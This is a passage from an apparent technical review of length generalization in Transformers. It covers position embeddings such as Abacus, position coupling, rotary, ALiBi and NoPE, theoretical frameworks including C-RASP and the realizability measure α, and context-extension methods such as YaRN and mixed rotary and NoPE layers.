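The model adds the two numbers in place 2, which are 48 and the previous total, 57, and writes the new total, 105, in reverse as 501. The column numbers align their digits. Each step involves only two numbers, however long the list is.

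After training on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, the models had a median accuracy of at least 90 percent on sums of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each. NoPE and FIRE models with the same scratchpad failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits, so writing out the steps was not enough on its own. A version with three position numbers per token, trained to multiply numbers of up to 10 digits, could multiply a 20-digit number by a 15-digit one with a median accuracy of at least about 79 percent.

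Deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s gave a similar result. With a scratchpad that recorded the answer after each symbol, NoPE and FIRE did well up to 35 symbols, while coupled positions gave almost perfect accuracy up to 100. The earlier paper by Cho and colleagues extends the idea to two dimensions. The model gets a board with mines and must write the number of neighbouring mines in each empty cell. After training on boards 5 to 9 cells wide, models with coupled row and column numbers stayed above 98 percent accuracy on boards up to 12 cells wide, while models with NoPE failed even at the training sizes.

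### A theory of which embedding suits which task

In these studies, people chose the numbering by thinking about the task. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, instead calculate whether an embedding suits a task, without training a Transformer. They study a single attention head with a causal mask, whose scores depend only on position:

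score(i, j) = φ(i) · Wφ(j)

Here φ(i) is the vector for position i, and W is a matrix of weights. The task specifies one target position for each i, such as i − 1 for the previous token. Their measure, α_L, takes three steps to compute:

1. Choose W by a standard fitting procedure, so that in an input of training length L₀ the target gets the highest score at each position, as far as the embedding allows.
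2. Keep W and calculate the scores for a longer input of length L.
3. Count the share of new positions where the target still has a higher score than every other token. This share is α_L.

For the previous-token task, let L₀ be 20 and L be 60, and count positions from 0. The 40 new positions are 20 to 59. With rotary embedding, the fitted scores peak at a distance of one token, so position 20 attends to 19, and position 59 to 58. All 40 new positions attend to the correct token, so α₆₀ is 1.

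A learned absolute embedding table has no rows for the new positions, so Han and colleagues reuse its last row for all of them. At position 40, for example, the tokens at positions 20 to 40 have the same vector and equal scores. The target therefore never has the highest score alone, and α₆₀ is 0. With ALiBi, the penalty is smallest at the current token, so a head that uses only position can never give the previous token the highest score, and α₆₀ is also 0. With sinusoidal embedding, α₆₀ is 0.45, or 18 of the 40 positions.

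The first theorem is that if W is right at every position of an input of length L₀, and α_L = 1, then W is right at every position of an input of length L. This follows almost directly from the causal mask. The first L₀ tokens cannot attend to later ones, so adding tokens leaves their scores unchanged, and the condition α_L = 1 ensures that W is right at the remaining positions.

The second theorem concerns relative embeddings whose score has a single highest peak at some distance. As L grows, α_L can approach 1 if and only if two conditions hold:

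- The target is the same distance back at all but a vanishing share of the new positions.
- The embedding can put its peak at that distance while also solving the task at length L₀.

The previous-token task meets both conditions with rotary embedding but fails the second with ALiBi. Copying the first half of an input into the second half fails the first condition with any relative embedding. The target is half the input length back, so it moves from 10 tokens back in an input of 20 to 30 tokens back in an input of 60, while the head's attention peak stays at a fixed distance. The head can be right at a few lengths, but it misses every new target once the input is more than twice as long as that distance.

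The theory also covers attending to the first token, a task that favours absolute embeddings. The learned table gives an α of 1 at every length. With rotary embedding, α falls from 0.80 at length 30 to 0.04 at length 512, because each new position is further from the first token. This supports the view that no scheme is best in general.

Han and colleagues compared α with the results of small trained Transformers in 2,625 measurements, covering five embeddings, seven tasks, three model sizes, five lengths and five random seeds. The table shows some of the averages. With a vocabulary of 12 symbols, random guessing is correct about 8 percent of the time.

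| Embedding | Target | α₆₀ | Accuracy on longer inputs, one layer and one head | Two layers, four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | previous token | 1.00 | 87% | 85% |
| Learned absolute | previous token | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| Learned absolute | first token | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Rotary | half the input back | 0 | 10% | 14% |
| ALiBi | previous token | 0 | 18% | 100% |

In the one-head models, α perfectly separated the 6 combinations of embedding and task that generalized from the 29 that did not. But it did no better than the rule of thumb that relative embeddings suit tasks with fixed distances and absolute embeddings suit tasks with fixed positions. Han and colleagues present α as an explanation of this rule, not a better predictor.

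The last row of the table shows the theory's main limit. A larger model can use token content or combine several heads to solve a task that a single position-only head cannot, so a low α does not rule out success. A high α is more reliable, but it describes the fitted matrix, not the trained model. For example, when rotary models had to attend to the first token, α was 0.80 at length 30 but accuracy was only 13 percent.

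Han and colleagues also exclude addition and sorting from the second theorem, because the right position in these tasks depends on the tokens. The theorem still suggests why plain relative embeddings have trouble with addition, where the distances n and 2n + 1 grow as the numbers get longer. Position coupling replaces these distances with fixed differences of 0 or 1 between position numbers.

### Do these embeddings give away the answer?

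An obvious objection to Abacus and position coupling is that they do the hard part for the model. If the main difficulty is finding the right digits to add, labeling the columns removes it, and the model only has to learn the 200 cases of single-column addition and apply them in order. Its success on 200-digit numbers would then not show that a Transformer can discover a general method of addition from short examples.

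Designing the labels also requires knowledge of the task. Addition, multiplication and the mine-counting task each needed their own numbering. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with an explicit structure. They leave open how to find suitable positions for tasks whose structure is hidden, such as ordinary language.

One reply is that people also align the columns before they add long numbers on paper, as McLeish and colleagues point out. Every position embedding also builds in some assumption about the task, such as ALiBi's assumption that nearby tokens matter more. The assumption behind Abacus is fairly broad, because a program can number the digits of any number in a text, whatever the task. With this numbering, one model learned both addition and subtraction and generalized to longer numbers on both. Combining Abacus with FIRE or rotary embedding improved addition compared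 with using FIRE or rotary embedding alone, so a language model might keep its usual embedding for everything else.

That last possibility remains untested, because McLeish and colleagues did not train on natural language. A language model would also have to split every number into single digits and reverse their order.

The objection is right that the models did not learn which digits belong together, and that someone would have to supply that information again for a new task. But the experiments do show that the failure came from how the model numbered the digits. Changing only the numbering, with the same training lengths, turned poor generalization into success at 200 digits. A small Transformer can learn to add and carry at lengths far beyond those it trained on, as long as it can locate the corresponding digits.

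## Does expressive power predict success on longer inputs?

Position coupling changed what the addition models learned without changing what Transformers in general can compute. The results on longer inputs may therefore have little to do with theorems about expressive power.

Turing completeness alone cannot explain results on longer inputs, because it only guarantees that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. A Turing-complete class contains a network that is right at every length, but it also contains networks that are right up to the training length and wrong beyond it. A more powerful class contains more of these wrong solutions, so greater expressive power is no reason to expect success on longer inputs.

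Accuracy during training is not enough to predict success on longer inputs either. Liu and colleagues compared sinusoidal embeddings with a simpler absolute embedding that grows in proportion to the position. On one task, models with either embedding did about equally well at the training length of 40, but the sinusoidal models did much worse at length 80. Different solutions can fit the same training data, so a theory of length generalization has to predict which one a model will learn.

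### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, who used index hints for addition, conjectured that Transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer.

The main restriction is that a RASP-L program may not do free arithmetic on positions. For example, when two n-digit numbers are written backwards, the tens digit of the second number is at position n + 3, but the program may not calculate n + 3 and read the digit there. With index hints, the program only has to find an earlier copy of the same hint letter, which RASP-L allows. The conjecture therefore fits the finding that hints make addition generalize.

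*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody had proved a link between short programs and length generalization, or fully defined RASP-L. Without a full definition, it is hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program, so the conjecture cannot firmly predict failure.

### An idealized learner

Huang and colleagues fill these gaps by replacing gradient descent with a learner they can analyze. For each length n, the learner selects from the causal Transformers that have room for n tokens and do the task correctly on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. It picks one that is as simple as possible, or very nearly so. They then ask whether this Transformer is also correct on inputs of between n/2 and n tokens.

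Their measure of simplicity adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the precision, and the sizes of the weights. It also includes a term for absolute position embeddings:

Σⱼ (score between position vectors p₁ and pⱼ)²

This term penalizes attention that depends on position alone and discourages accidental attention between positions farther apart than any seen in training.

Two further assumptions make learned absolute embeddings manageable. First, an input may start at any available position, like the randomly shifted inputs of Liu and colleagues, and the model must do the task correctly wherever it starts. A longer test input then contains new distances but no new position vectors. Second, what the position vectors contribute to the calculation must stay the same when the whole input shifts. The score between two position vectors can then depend only on the distance between their positions.

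Together with the simplicity term, this limits position-based attention to short distances. For example, if the model stores scores in steps of 1/8, each distance with a nonzero score adds at least 1/64 to the sum. If the sum stays below 2 at all lengths, fewer than 128 distances can have nonzero scores.

The main theorem says that the learner is guaranteed to succeed, with its measure of complexity staying bounded, exactly when a single idealized Transformer can do the task at every length using position in only two ways:

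- as a label that repeats with a fixed period, such as "odd position" or "even position"
- as a preference for tokens at particular short distances, such as the previous token

Success means that once the training length reaches some N₀, every Transformer the learner picks is correct on inputs up to twice the training length. The learner succeeds because bounded complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once training covers all of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

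For NoPE, the same guarantee holds if the idealized Transformer can do the task without either use of position. Many such tasks can be written in C-RASP, a programming language that gathers information by counting earlier tokens. Huang and colleagues extend C-RASP with periodic labels and short distances to cover absolute embeddings.

One task with a guarantee of length generalization is predicting the next symbol from the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In "acada", c followed the first a and d followed the second, so the correct prediction after the last a is c or d with probability 1/2 each. The first layer copies each symbol to the next position, and the second attends to every position that received an a. The same mechanism is enough to copy a string in which no symbol repeats.

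The framework gives no guarantee for several familiar tasks. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) lists three that even the extended C-RASP cannot express: deciding whether the number of 1s is even or odd, matching nested brackets of two types, and checking a binary sum. It cannot express bracket matching for the same reason it cannot express palindromes. When a run of opening brackets is followed by closing ones, the closing brackets must repeat the opening ones in reverse.

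Huang and colleagues report that experiments on algorithmic tasks and formal languages confirmed both the successes and the failures that the theory predicted. But the theory assumes away much of what goes wrong with absolute embeddings in practice. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, inputs always started at the first position, so training never updated the vectors for later positions. The theory's idealized learner also rejects every table of position vectors that treats equal distances differently, while gradient descent has no such rule. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights favor small values of their position term, which would make real training behave somewhat like the idealized learner. Liu and colleagues found random shifts helpful but imperfect, which is consistent with this partial similarity.

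### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem does not give the size of N₀. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) calculates such a length for Transformers with several layers, fixed precision, a causal mask and no position embeddings.

At fixed precision, such a model behaves like a finite-state machine that never returns to a state it has left. Intuitively, keys and values accumulate as the model reads, and nothing removes them. Henry and colleagues combine the correct model and the learned model into one machine of this kind, which moves to a special state as soon as the two disagree. If the machine can change state at most C times and can reach the special state at all, some string of at most C symbols takes it there. Therefore, if the two models agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on all strings.

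For example, suppose one model outputs 1 once the input starts with "a" and later contains a "b", and a second model also requires another "a" after that "b". The shortest string on which they disagree is "ab", so 2 is the shortest training length that can distinguish them.

Real training uses a limited number of random strings, so Henry and colleagues also bound the error on longer random strings. With N training strings of length up to K, an alphabet of s letters, and a constant B′ that depends on the sizes of the two models, the error is with high probability at most

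B′ / (N · a(K))

where a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a chance of 1/s. It is a lower limit on how often a random string of length K drives the machine to a final state. For two letters and C = 20, it changes as follows.

| Training length K | a(K) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000001 |
| 30 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.56 |
| 60 | almost 1 |

Increasing the training length from 20 to 40 therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 590,000, while increasing it from 40 to 60 reduces that number by less than half. Their experiments support the prediction that longer training strings can help far more than additional short ones, as does the earlier result that training on longer sums disproportionately increased the length of sums the model could solve.

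The guarantee is too pessimistic to explain most experiments. Henry and colleagues prove that any bound on the number of state changes must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers and to the number of values the model's arithmetic can represent. A 16-bit format has up to 65,536 values, so the training length the guarantee requires is probably far above the 20 or 40 symbols of a typical small study. A finite-state machine also cannot decide at every length whether a string has more 1s than 0s, although small Transformers often generalize well on that task. Higher precision would make the task possible at every length, but Henry and colleagues note that no algorithm can then compute a sufficient training length in the worst case.

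Position embeddings would also undermine this proof. An embedding that repeats every two positions makes the machine alternate between an "odd" and an "even" state, so it does return to earlier states. With a learned table of absolute position embeddings, two models can agree on every string up to length C and still have different vectors for position C + 1. Any bound would have to restrict the embedding, as Huang and colleagues do.

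### Turing Programs

Another approach is to choose a chain of thought in which each step generalizes easily to longer inputs. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* uses the fact that a Turing machine changes only one cell of its tape at a time. A model can therefore carry out any algorithm by copying the whole tape at each step with a small change. A model that can copy long strings should then be able to run long computations.

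For 4324 + 139, the model writes the following lines. The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits the model is adding. The brackets hold the carry and the result so far.

| Line | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | |
| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^(0,4463) | 4 + nothing = 4 |
| 4463 | |

The position embedding is Hard-ALiBi, which earlier work found effective for copying. In some heads, each token can attend only to the nearest m tokens, with a different m for each head. The remaining heads have no position embedding and can attend to everything. For addition, the best version tested had 6 restricted heads out of 16, with windows of one to six tokens.

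A model with 150 million parameters, trained on numbers of up to 50 digits, added 100-digit numbers with 98 percent accuracy. Models trained the same way reached about 97 percent when multiplying a 100-digit number by a number of one or three digits. Another model, trained to perform gradient descent on up to 50 data points, was then tested on 80, and over 95 percent of its answers were close enough to count as correct. The scratchpads of Kazemnejad and colleagues had helped only with addition. Results still varied considerably between training runs, though less than in the earlier work on 100-digit sums.

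The test is easier than it appears because the models never attend to more than 500 tokens, the same number as in training. Older tokens drop out of the context. Longer numbers therefore increase the distance from each digit to its copy in the previous line, but not the size of the context. The experiments test new distances at a fixed context length, much like Nevermann and Gros's copying task.

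To test the method beyond arithmetic, the researchers generated ten random Turing machines, each with 5 states and 15 symbols. They trained a model on random tapes of 2 to 50 symbols to predict the result of one machine step, including the complete new tape. The predictions remained almost perfect on tapes two to three times longer.

The model carries out only one step of a Turing machine, not a full run. It has to learn 75 rules, one for each combination of state and symbol, and copy the rest of the tape. Small errors would add up over a long run. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, only 37 percent of runs would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake.

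The accompanying theorem has a similar limit. It shows that a RASP program without direct index arithmetic can simulate a Turing machine for a number of steps exponential in n, provided that no sequence of n symbols occurs twice on the tape. The program copies by searching the previous tape for the last n symbols it wrote, then writing the symbol that follows them. If n = 2 and the tape is "abcabd", the symbol to write after "ab" is ambiguous because both c and d follow it.

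Random tapes rarely contain such repeats, but ordinary computations often create them. The two-state machine from the beginning, which checks for an even number of a's, replaces every a with a b. This leaves a tape of only b's, so the theorem does not cover the machine on long inputs. The theorem also requires a machine to stay within the cells of its input, although random padding can provide more room. The result therefore falls short of Turing completeness, but it identifies copying as the skill that has to generalize.

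### Seven theories against the same experiments

Each theory so far came with experiments chosen by its own proponents. Altabaa and colleagues instead derived predictions from seven theories for the same set of tasks, proving new results where a prediction was missing. They then trained models on those tasks. The theories cover models that answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Six describe what a Transformer can compute, and the seventh, sensitivity, describes what it can learn.

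In the length generalization tests, models were trained on inputs of sizes 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32 and tested on sizes up to 256. Input size is the number of bits, bracket pairs or graph nodes, depending on the task. The tests used three model sizes, from two layers with 64 entries per vector to eight layers with 256, and five random seeds.

They also compared nine position settings: NoPE, NoPE with a start token, sinusoidal, rotary, rotary with rescaled angles (YaRN), T5's bias, ALiBi, and two other relative schemes (Shaw and DeBERTa). The 27 combinations of model size and position setting required 135 training runs per task.

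A task counts as solved if at least one of these runs scores above 90 percent at every tested size, on a scale where guessing scores 0. For a yes-or-no question, a score of 90 percent means that about 95 percent of the answers are correct. The table shows how often each theory's predictions of success and failure were right on the 16 tasks.

| Theory | How it models a Transformer | Predicted successes that occurred | Predicted failures that occurred | Total correct |
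|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | each head picks one earlier token | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | a shallow circuit, based on hard attention without a mask | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | a shallow circuit that can also count | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | a program that counts earlier tokens | 5 of 7 | 8 of 9 | 13 of 16 |
| MPC | many computers that exchange messages in a few rounds | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 16 |
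| BAPO | a short summary and a few tokens pass from the first part of the input to the rest | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | a learner that struggles if single bits often change the answer | 4 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

TC⁰ and MPC, the theories under which Transformers have the most expressive power, predicted success on 14 tasks and were right about only six. Predictions of failure were more reliable. One would expect this if expressive power is necessary but not sufficient for success.

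However, the models failed on 10 of the 16 tasks, so always predicting failure would also get 10 right. Among the theories that apply to every task, only C-RASP did better than this baseline. Its predictions compare with the results as follows.

| Task | C-RASP predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1, or is any bit 1? | success | solved |
| Are at least half of the bits 1? | success | solved |
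| Is the number of 1s even or odd? | failure | not solved |
| AND or OR of a few bits at fixed, hidden positions | success | solved |
| Even or odd number of 1s at a few fixed, hidden positions | success | solved |
| Binary addition | failure | not solved |
| One type of bracket, nested at most 4 deep | success | not solved |
| One type of bracket, any depth | success | solved |
| Two types of brackets, nested at most 4 deep | success | not solved |
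| Two types of brackets, any depth | failure | not solved |
| One-step retrieval | failure | solved |
| Two- and three-step retrieval (two tasks) | failure | not solved |
| Finding an edge, a directed path or an undirected path in a graph (three tasks) | failure | not solved |

"Solved" is a generous label because it is based on the best of 135 runs. For a single type of bracket nested to any depth, only one of the 27 combinations succeeded, with one of its five seeds. Without that run, C-RASP's score would drop to 12.

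Results look worse when averaged over many runs. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) measured accuracy at about ten times the training length. Accuracy was 100 percent for a task that depends on the first symbol. For deciding which of two symbols is in the majority, it averaged 83 to 91 percent over 20 runs and did not improve steadily as the longest training input grew from 11 to 51 symbols.

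Brackets with unlimited nesting were easier than brackets with a limit of four. In these tasks, the model has to predict which symbols may come next. Without a limit, the answer depends only on whether any bracket is still open. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, the average over the text so far is zero when all brackets are closed, whatever the length. With a limit of four, the model must also detect a depth of exactly four, where the average is 4/t at position t. This value shrinks as the text gets longer, which probably makes it harder to learn from short examples.

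### The retrieval task that C-RASP gets wrong

In one-step retrieval, the model must find the previous occurrence of the last symbol and output the symbol that followed it. For "acada", the answer is d. Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP cannot express this task, but models solved it with 5 of the 27 combinations of size and position setting.

Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether a string of a's, b's and e's contains two b's with nothing but e's between them. Huang and colleagues had shown that C-RASP cannot solve this problem. The proof puts a marker q before every a and b and doubles every e, so "beb" becomes "qbeeqb". One-step retrieval from the second q goes back to the first q and returns the b after it, which is the last letter before the e's. If a C-RASP program could do this retrieval, C-RASP could also solve the original problem, so no such program exists.

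Altabaa and colleagues attribute the wrong prediction to how C-RASP models attention. A C-RASP count gives all matching tokens equal weight and cannot vary with the current token's query. They show that this can make programs very large. Suppose an input lists 2ᵐ keys, each with a value of +1 or −1, followed by a query for the value of one key. A single softmax head can retrieve it using vectors of m + 2 entries. A C-RASP program's counts cannot depend on which key is queried, so together they must preserve all the values. With about a million keys (m = 20), the softmax head needs vectors of 22 entries, while the program needs at least 52,429 counts.

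That theorem concerns a growing number of keys, but the retrieval task has an alphabet of only four symbols, so a program can handle each possible query separately. The program still cannot tell which copy came last, because a count does not record order. The guaranteed task of Huang and colleagues avoids this difficulty by giving every earlier copy equal weight.

The version of C-RASP in the comparison describes Transformers without position embeddings (NoPE), but the experiment counted the best result from nine settings. Relative position embeddings succeeded on this task, and they can supply the missing preference for recent tokens. The prediction of failure may have been correct for NoPE alone.

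### Failures of learning

A theory can also predict a failure correctly but explain it wrongly. Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP all predict that Transformers cannot decide at every length whether the number of 1s is even or odd. But in a separate experiment that trained and tested at the same length, a four-layer rotary model failed even on eight-bit strings. There are only 256 of these, and the training set had 65,536 examples, so most strings appeared many times. Accuracy on a sample of the training examples was only 49.7 to 59.1 percent across the five seeds.

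Limits on expressive power cannot explain this, because a network could in principle memorize 256 answers. Altabaa and colleagues think sensitivity explains it better. Sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes to a string that would change the answer, averaged over all strings. For parity, every such change does, so the sensitivity is n for a string of n bits. For majority, it is only about √n, because most changes leave the majority as it was. Earlier work had shown that highly sensitive tasks confine good weight settings to small, isolated regions that training is unlikely to find.

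The failure at eight bits may also depend on how the models were trained. Most of Kazemnejad and colleagues' much larger models mastered their training lengths, which for this task also went up to eight bits.

Models trained with feedback only on the final answer also did not learn to tell whether a particular edge was in a graph's list of edges. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and gave feedback on every edge, models learned the task at most sizes, and one combination generalized from 32 nodes to 256.

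### Which embedding worked on which task

No position setting succeeded on all tasks. Several tasks worked only with particular ones.

| Task | Setting that generalized |
|---|---|
| Look up one of the first 20 symbols by its position | sinusoidal |
| One-step retrieval | relative embeddings |
| One type of bracket, any depth | NoPE with a start token |
| Find an edge, with feedback on every edge | Shaw's relative embedding |

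The first three results fit what each task requires. Looking up a symbol by position needs absolute positions, and the test used only positions that occurred in training. Retrieval needs a preference for recent tokens. Matching a single type of bracket requires only counting, which a causal mask and a start token make possible.

This agrees with Han and colleagues' view that the embedding should fit the task. It also limits what C-RASP can explain, because its 13 correct predictions are about whether any of the nine settings would work, not which one. Huang and colleagues' framework begins to address which one works by giving separate conditions for NoPE and absolute embeddings, but it does not yet cover rotary embedding, ALiBi or T5's bias.

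## Do the findings hold in large language models?

Some of the small-model findings also hold in large language models. Rotary embedding still fails on inputs longer than those used in training, and removing position embeddings helps. But developers can train language models on long inputs, and rotary embedding usually does better than no position embedding at the lengths used in training.

### A comparison at 1.3 billion parameters

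Kazemnejad and colleagues, who had ranked NoPE first on their small tasks, also trained three language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, mostly computer code. The models used rotary embedding, ALiBi or NoPE, with training inputs of 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity on up to 200 tokens at the end of each file, varying only how much of the file the model received. The table gives the results for files of 2,750 to 3,000 tokens.

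| Context length | 512 | 1,024 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 2.85 | 2.67 | 2.62 | 2.50 | 3.84 | 41.2 | 536 |
| ALiBi | 2.83 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 3.68 | 13.8 | 150 |
| Rotary | 2.77 | 2.61 | 3.32 | 156 | 507 | 675 | 760 |

Rotary embedding did slightly better than NoPE and ALiBi up to the training length, then failed first. NoPE and ALiBi held steady to 1,400 tokens, got worse at 1,600 and had clearly failed by 1,800. Kazemnejad and colleagues write that both generalize up to 1,800 tokens, almost twice the training length, which is more than their figures support. NoPE made better use of the extra text than ALiBi. Between 1,024 and 1,400 tokens, its perplexity fell in 11 of the 12 groups of files long enough for the test, while ALiBi's fell in only three.

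When Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned these models on their small tasks, all three performed identically. The inputs in those tasks are much shorter than 1,024 tokens, so pretraining had already covered every position in the tests. This preliminary result doesn't contradict the small-model ranking, but it makes the ranking less important. If pretraining includes long enough inputs, the choice of embedding may not matter much, even when a task's training examples are short.

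### Why perplexity can hide a failure

Most ordinary text is predictable from nearby words, so a model that fails to use distant text has only slightly higher perplexity. Suppose one token in a thousand is predictable only from distant text, and a model that ignores this text gives the token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9. The loss on that token rises by ln 900, or about 6.8, but the average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.0068, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.07.

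In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) rescaled a rotary model's angles for inputs of twice the training length, without further training. They compared the rescaled model with one that received only as much of the text as fitted into the training length. Perplexity stayed steady for both, but neither could retrieve information placed far from the question. Judged by perplexity alone, the rescaling looks successful, though it worked no better than cutting off the text.

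### Why rotary embedding became standard

Models learn faster with rotary position embeddings than with no position embeddings (NoPE). In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 billion parameters on 750 billion tokens. The rotary model reached a validation loss of 1.52, and the NoPE model reached 1.58. The rotary model was also more accurate on all five standard tests, by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points.

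Gelberg and colleagues trace the difference to the start of training. Token vectors begin as small random numbers, so they are all nearly equal. Without position embeddings, they get nearly equal attention weights, and the gradients that would change the queries and keys are close to zero. Rotary embedding gives different scores at different distances even if all the tokens are identical, so the model can start learning right away to favor the previous token, for example. They measured the gradients toward two common patterns, attending to the current token and attending to the previous one. The gradients were larger with rotary embedding in every layer, and the gap grew in deeper layers. A NoPE model can represent the same patterns but takes longer to learn them.

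Rotary embedding is also easy to modify. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) points out that software computes the rotations in advance, so changing the angles adds no computation and requires no changes to the attention code. This made it practical to extend models to longer inputs after pretraining.

### Position interpolation and YaRN

Simply continuing to train a rotary model on longer inputs works poorly. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) cites an experiment in which 10,000 training steps on sequences of 8,192 tokens raised LLaMA's usable length from 2,048 to only 2,560 tokens.

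*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) uses position interpolation, which scales the new positions down to fit the original range. If s is the new context length divided by the original one, the model treats position m as m/s, which is the same as dividing every rotation angle by s.

Llama 2 has a training length of 4,096 tokens. One of its slow pairs of entries turns by 0.001 radians per token, so it reached an angle of about 4.1 radians in training, less than a full turn of 6.28. Extending the context to 65,536 tokens, 16 times the training length, would take the angle to 65.5 radians. Dividing each position by 16 brings the maximum angle back to 4.1.

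The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and completed 652 full turns in training, so longer inputs don't produce new angles. For this pair, interpolation is harmful because it reduces the angle between neighboring tokens from 57 degrees to less than 4, which makes their order harder to detect.

YaRN therefore treats the pairs differently. If a pair made r full turns within the training length, its new angle per token is

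θ′ = (1 − γ) · θ/s + γ · θ, with γ = (r − 1)/31

where γ is set to 0 if r is below 1 and to 1 if r is above 32. These limits are the ones that Peng and colleagues recommend for Llama models.

| Original angle per token | Full turns in training | Position interpolation | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 652 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 0.000625 | 0.0023 |
| 0.001 | 0.65 | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 |

YaRN leaves the frequencies of the 21 fastest of Llama 2's 64 pairs unchanged, divides those of the 18 slowest by 16, and divides those of the other 25 by factors between 1 and 16. It also multiplies the attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is 1.63 for s = 16. This sharpens attention, much like the factor that Wang and colleagues applied to their NoPE model.

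Position interpolation and YaRN both normally include further training. Position interpolation extended LLaMA models to as many as 32,768 tokens with 1,000 training steps, although Peng and colleagues write that earlier models fine-tuned this way began to degrade at about eight times the original length. YaRN extended Llama 2's context 16-fold with 400 steps on 64k-token segments, about 1.7 billion tokens in total. Another 200 steps at the same segment length produced a model for 128k tokens. Since that model was trained on 64k-token inputs, only the second half of its range is extrapolation.

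Peng and colleagues also report that a variant of YaRN that adjusts the scale factor s to the length of the current input more than doubles the usable length without further training. The cropping experiment gives reason to doubt such results when they are based on perplexity.

Gelberg and colleagues argue that the problem is unavoidable without further training. Earlier work had found that heads use the fast pairs mainly to attend by position and the slow pairs mainly to match content. Any rescaling that avoids angles not seen in training has to shrink the angles of the slow pairs. In the example, the angle between two tokens 4,000 places apart falls from 4 radians to 0.25, so a head that matches their content gives them a different score. Further training lets the model adjust to the rescaled angles.

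### Mixing rotary and NoPE layers

Another approach is to use rotary embedding only where it helps. Yang and colleagues alternated rotary and NoPE layers in their 8-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it on inputs of up to 65,536 tokens. They then tested how well it could find a sentence hidden in a 128,000-token text, with 10 as a perfect score.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Rotary in every layer | 7.40 |
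| Alternating layers, base 10,000 | 8.04 |
| Alternating layers, base 4 million | 6.20 |
| Alternating layers, base 10,000, rotary layers limited to a window of 8,192 tokens | 9.56 |

The attention weights suggest an explanation. In the mixed models, the NoPE layers attended strongly to the hidden sentence, while the rotary layers attended mostly to recent tokens and almost never to that sentence. The training did not require this difference. With a larger base, which slows the rotations, the rotary layers attended to more distant tokens, and the share of the NoPE layers' attention on the hidden sentence fell from 0.077 to 0.037. Yang and colleagues conclude that distant attention in the rotary layers adds noise, so they restricted it to a window.

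Their final design repeats a block of three rotary layers, each with a window of 4,096 tokens, and one NoPE layer that attends to the whole input. They trained this model and an ordinary rotary model on 5 trillion tokens, lengthening the inputs from 8k to 32k and then 128k toward the end. For the ordinary model, they also raised the rotary base to 8 million. The table shows scores on RULER, a set of long-context tests.

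| Test | Model | 8k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Rotary | 96.6 | 89.1 | 83.0 | 57.1 |
| Retrieval | Mixed | 96.1 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 74.8 |
| Question answering | Rotary | 53.5 | 45.5 | 36.0 | 30.0 |
| Question answering | Mixed | 55.5 | 49.0 | 46.0 | 42.5 |

Only the last column tests extrapolation. The mixed model was already well ahead at 128k, a length both models had trained on, so part of its advantage comes from handling familiar lengths better. It matched the rotary model on most short tests and trained nearly twice as fast at 128k, because three quarters of its layers have a short window.

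The results do not isolate the effect of removing position embeddings. In the earlier experiment, alternating the layers added 0.64 points and the window added another 1.52. The main comparison also has no model that combines the windows with rotary embedding in every layer.

Other groups have had good results with the same mixture. *SWAN-GPT* (2025) reports robust performance far beyond the training length and describes how to convert existing models by continuing their pretraining. *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (2026) proposes a different kind of attention, and the mixture was consistently the strongest baseline in its experiments.

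The rotary layers still matter for long inputs. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) found that in models that mix rotary and NoPE layers, the NoPE attention was broader and focused on the relevant text more often. But random noise hurt long-context performance more when added to the rotary attention than to the NoPE attention. Plausibly, the NoPE layers roughly locate the relevant text and the rotary layers work out the details.

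### Where rotary embedding helps and where it harms

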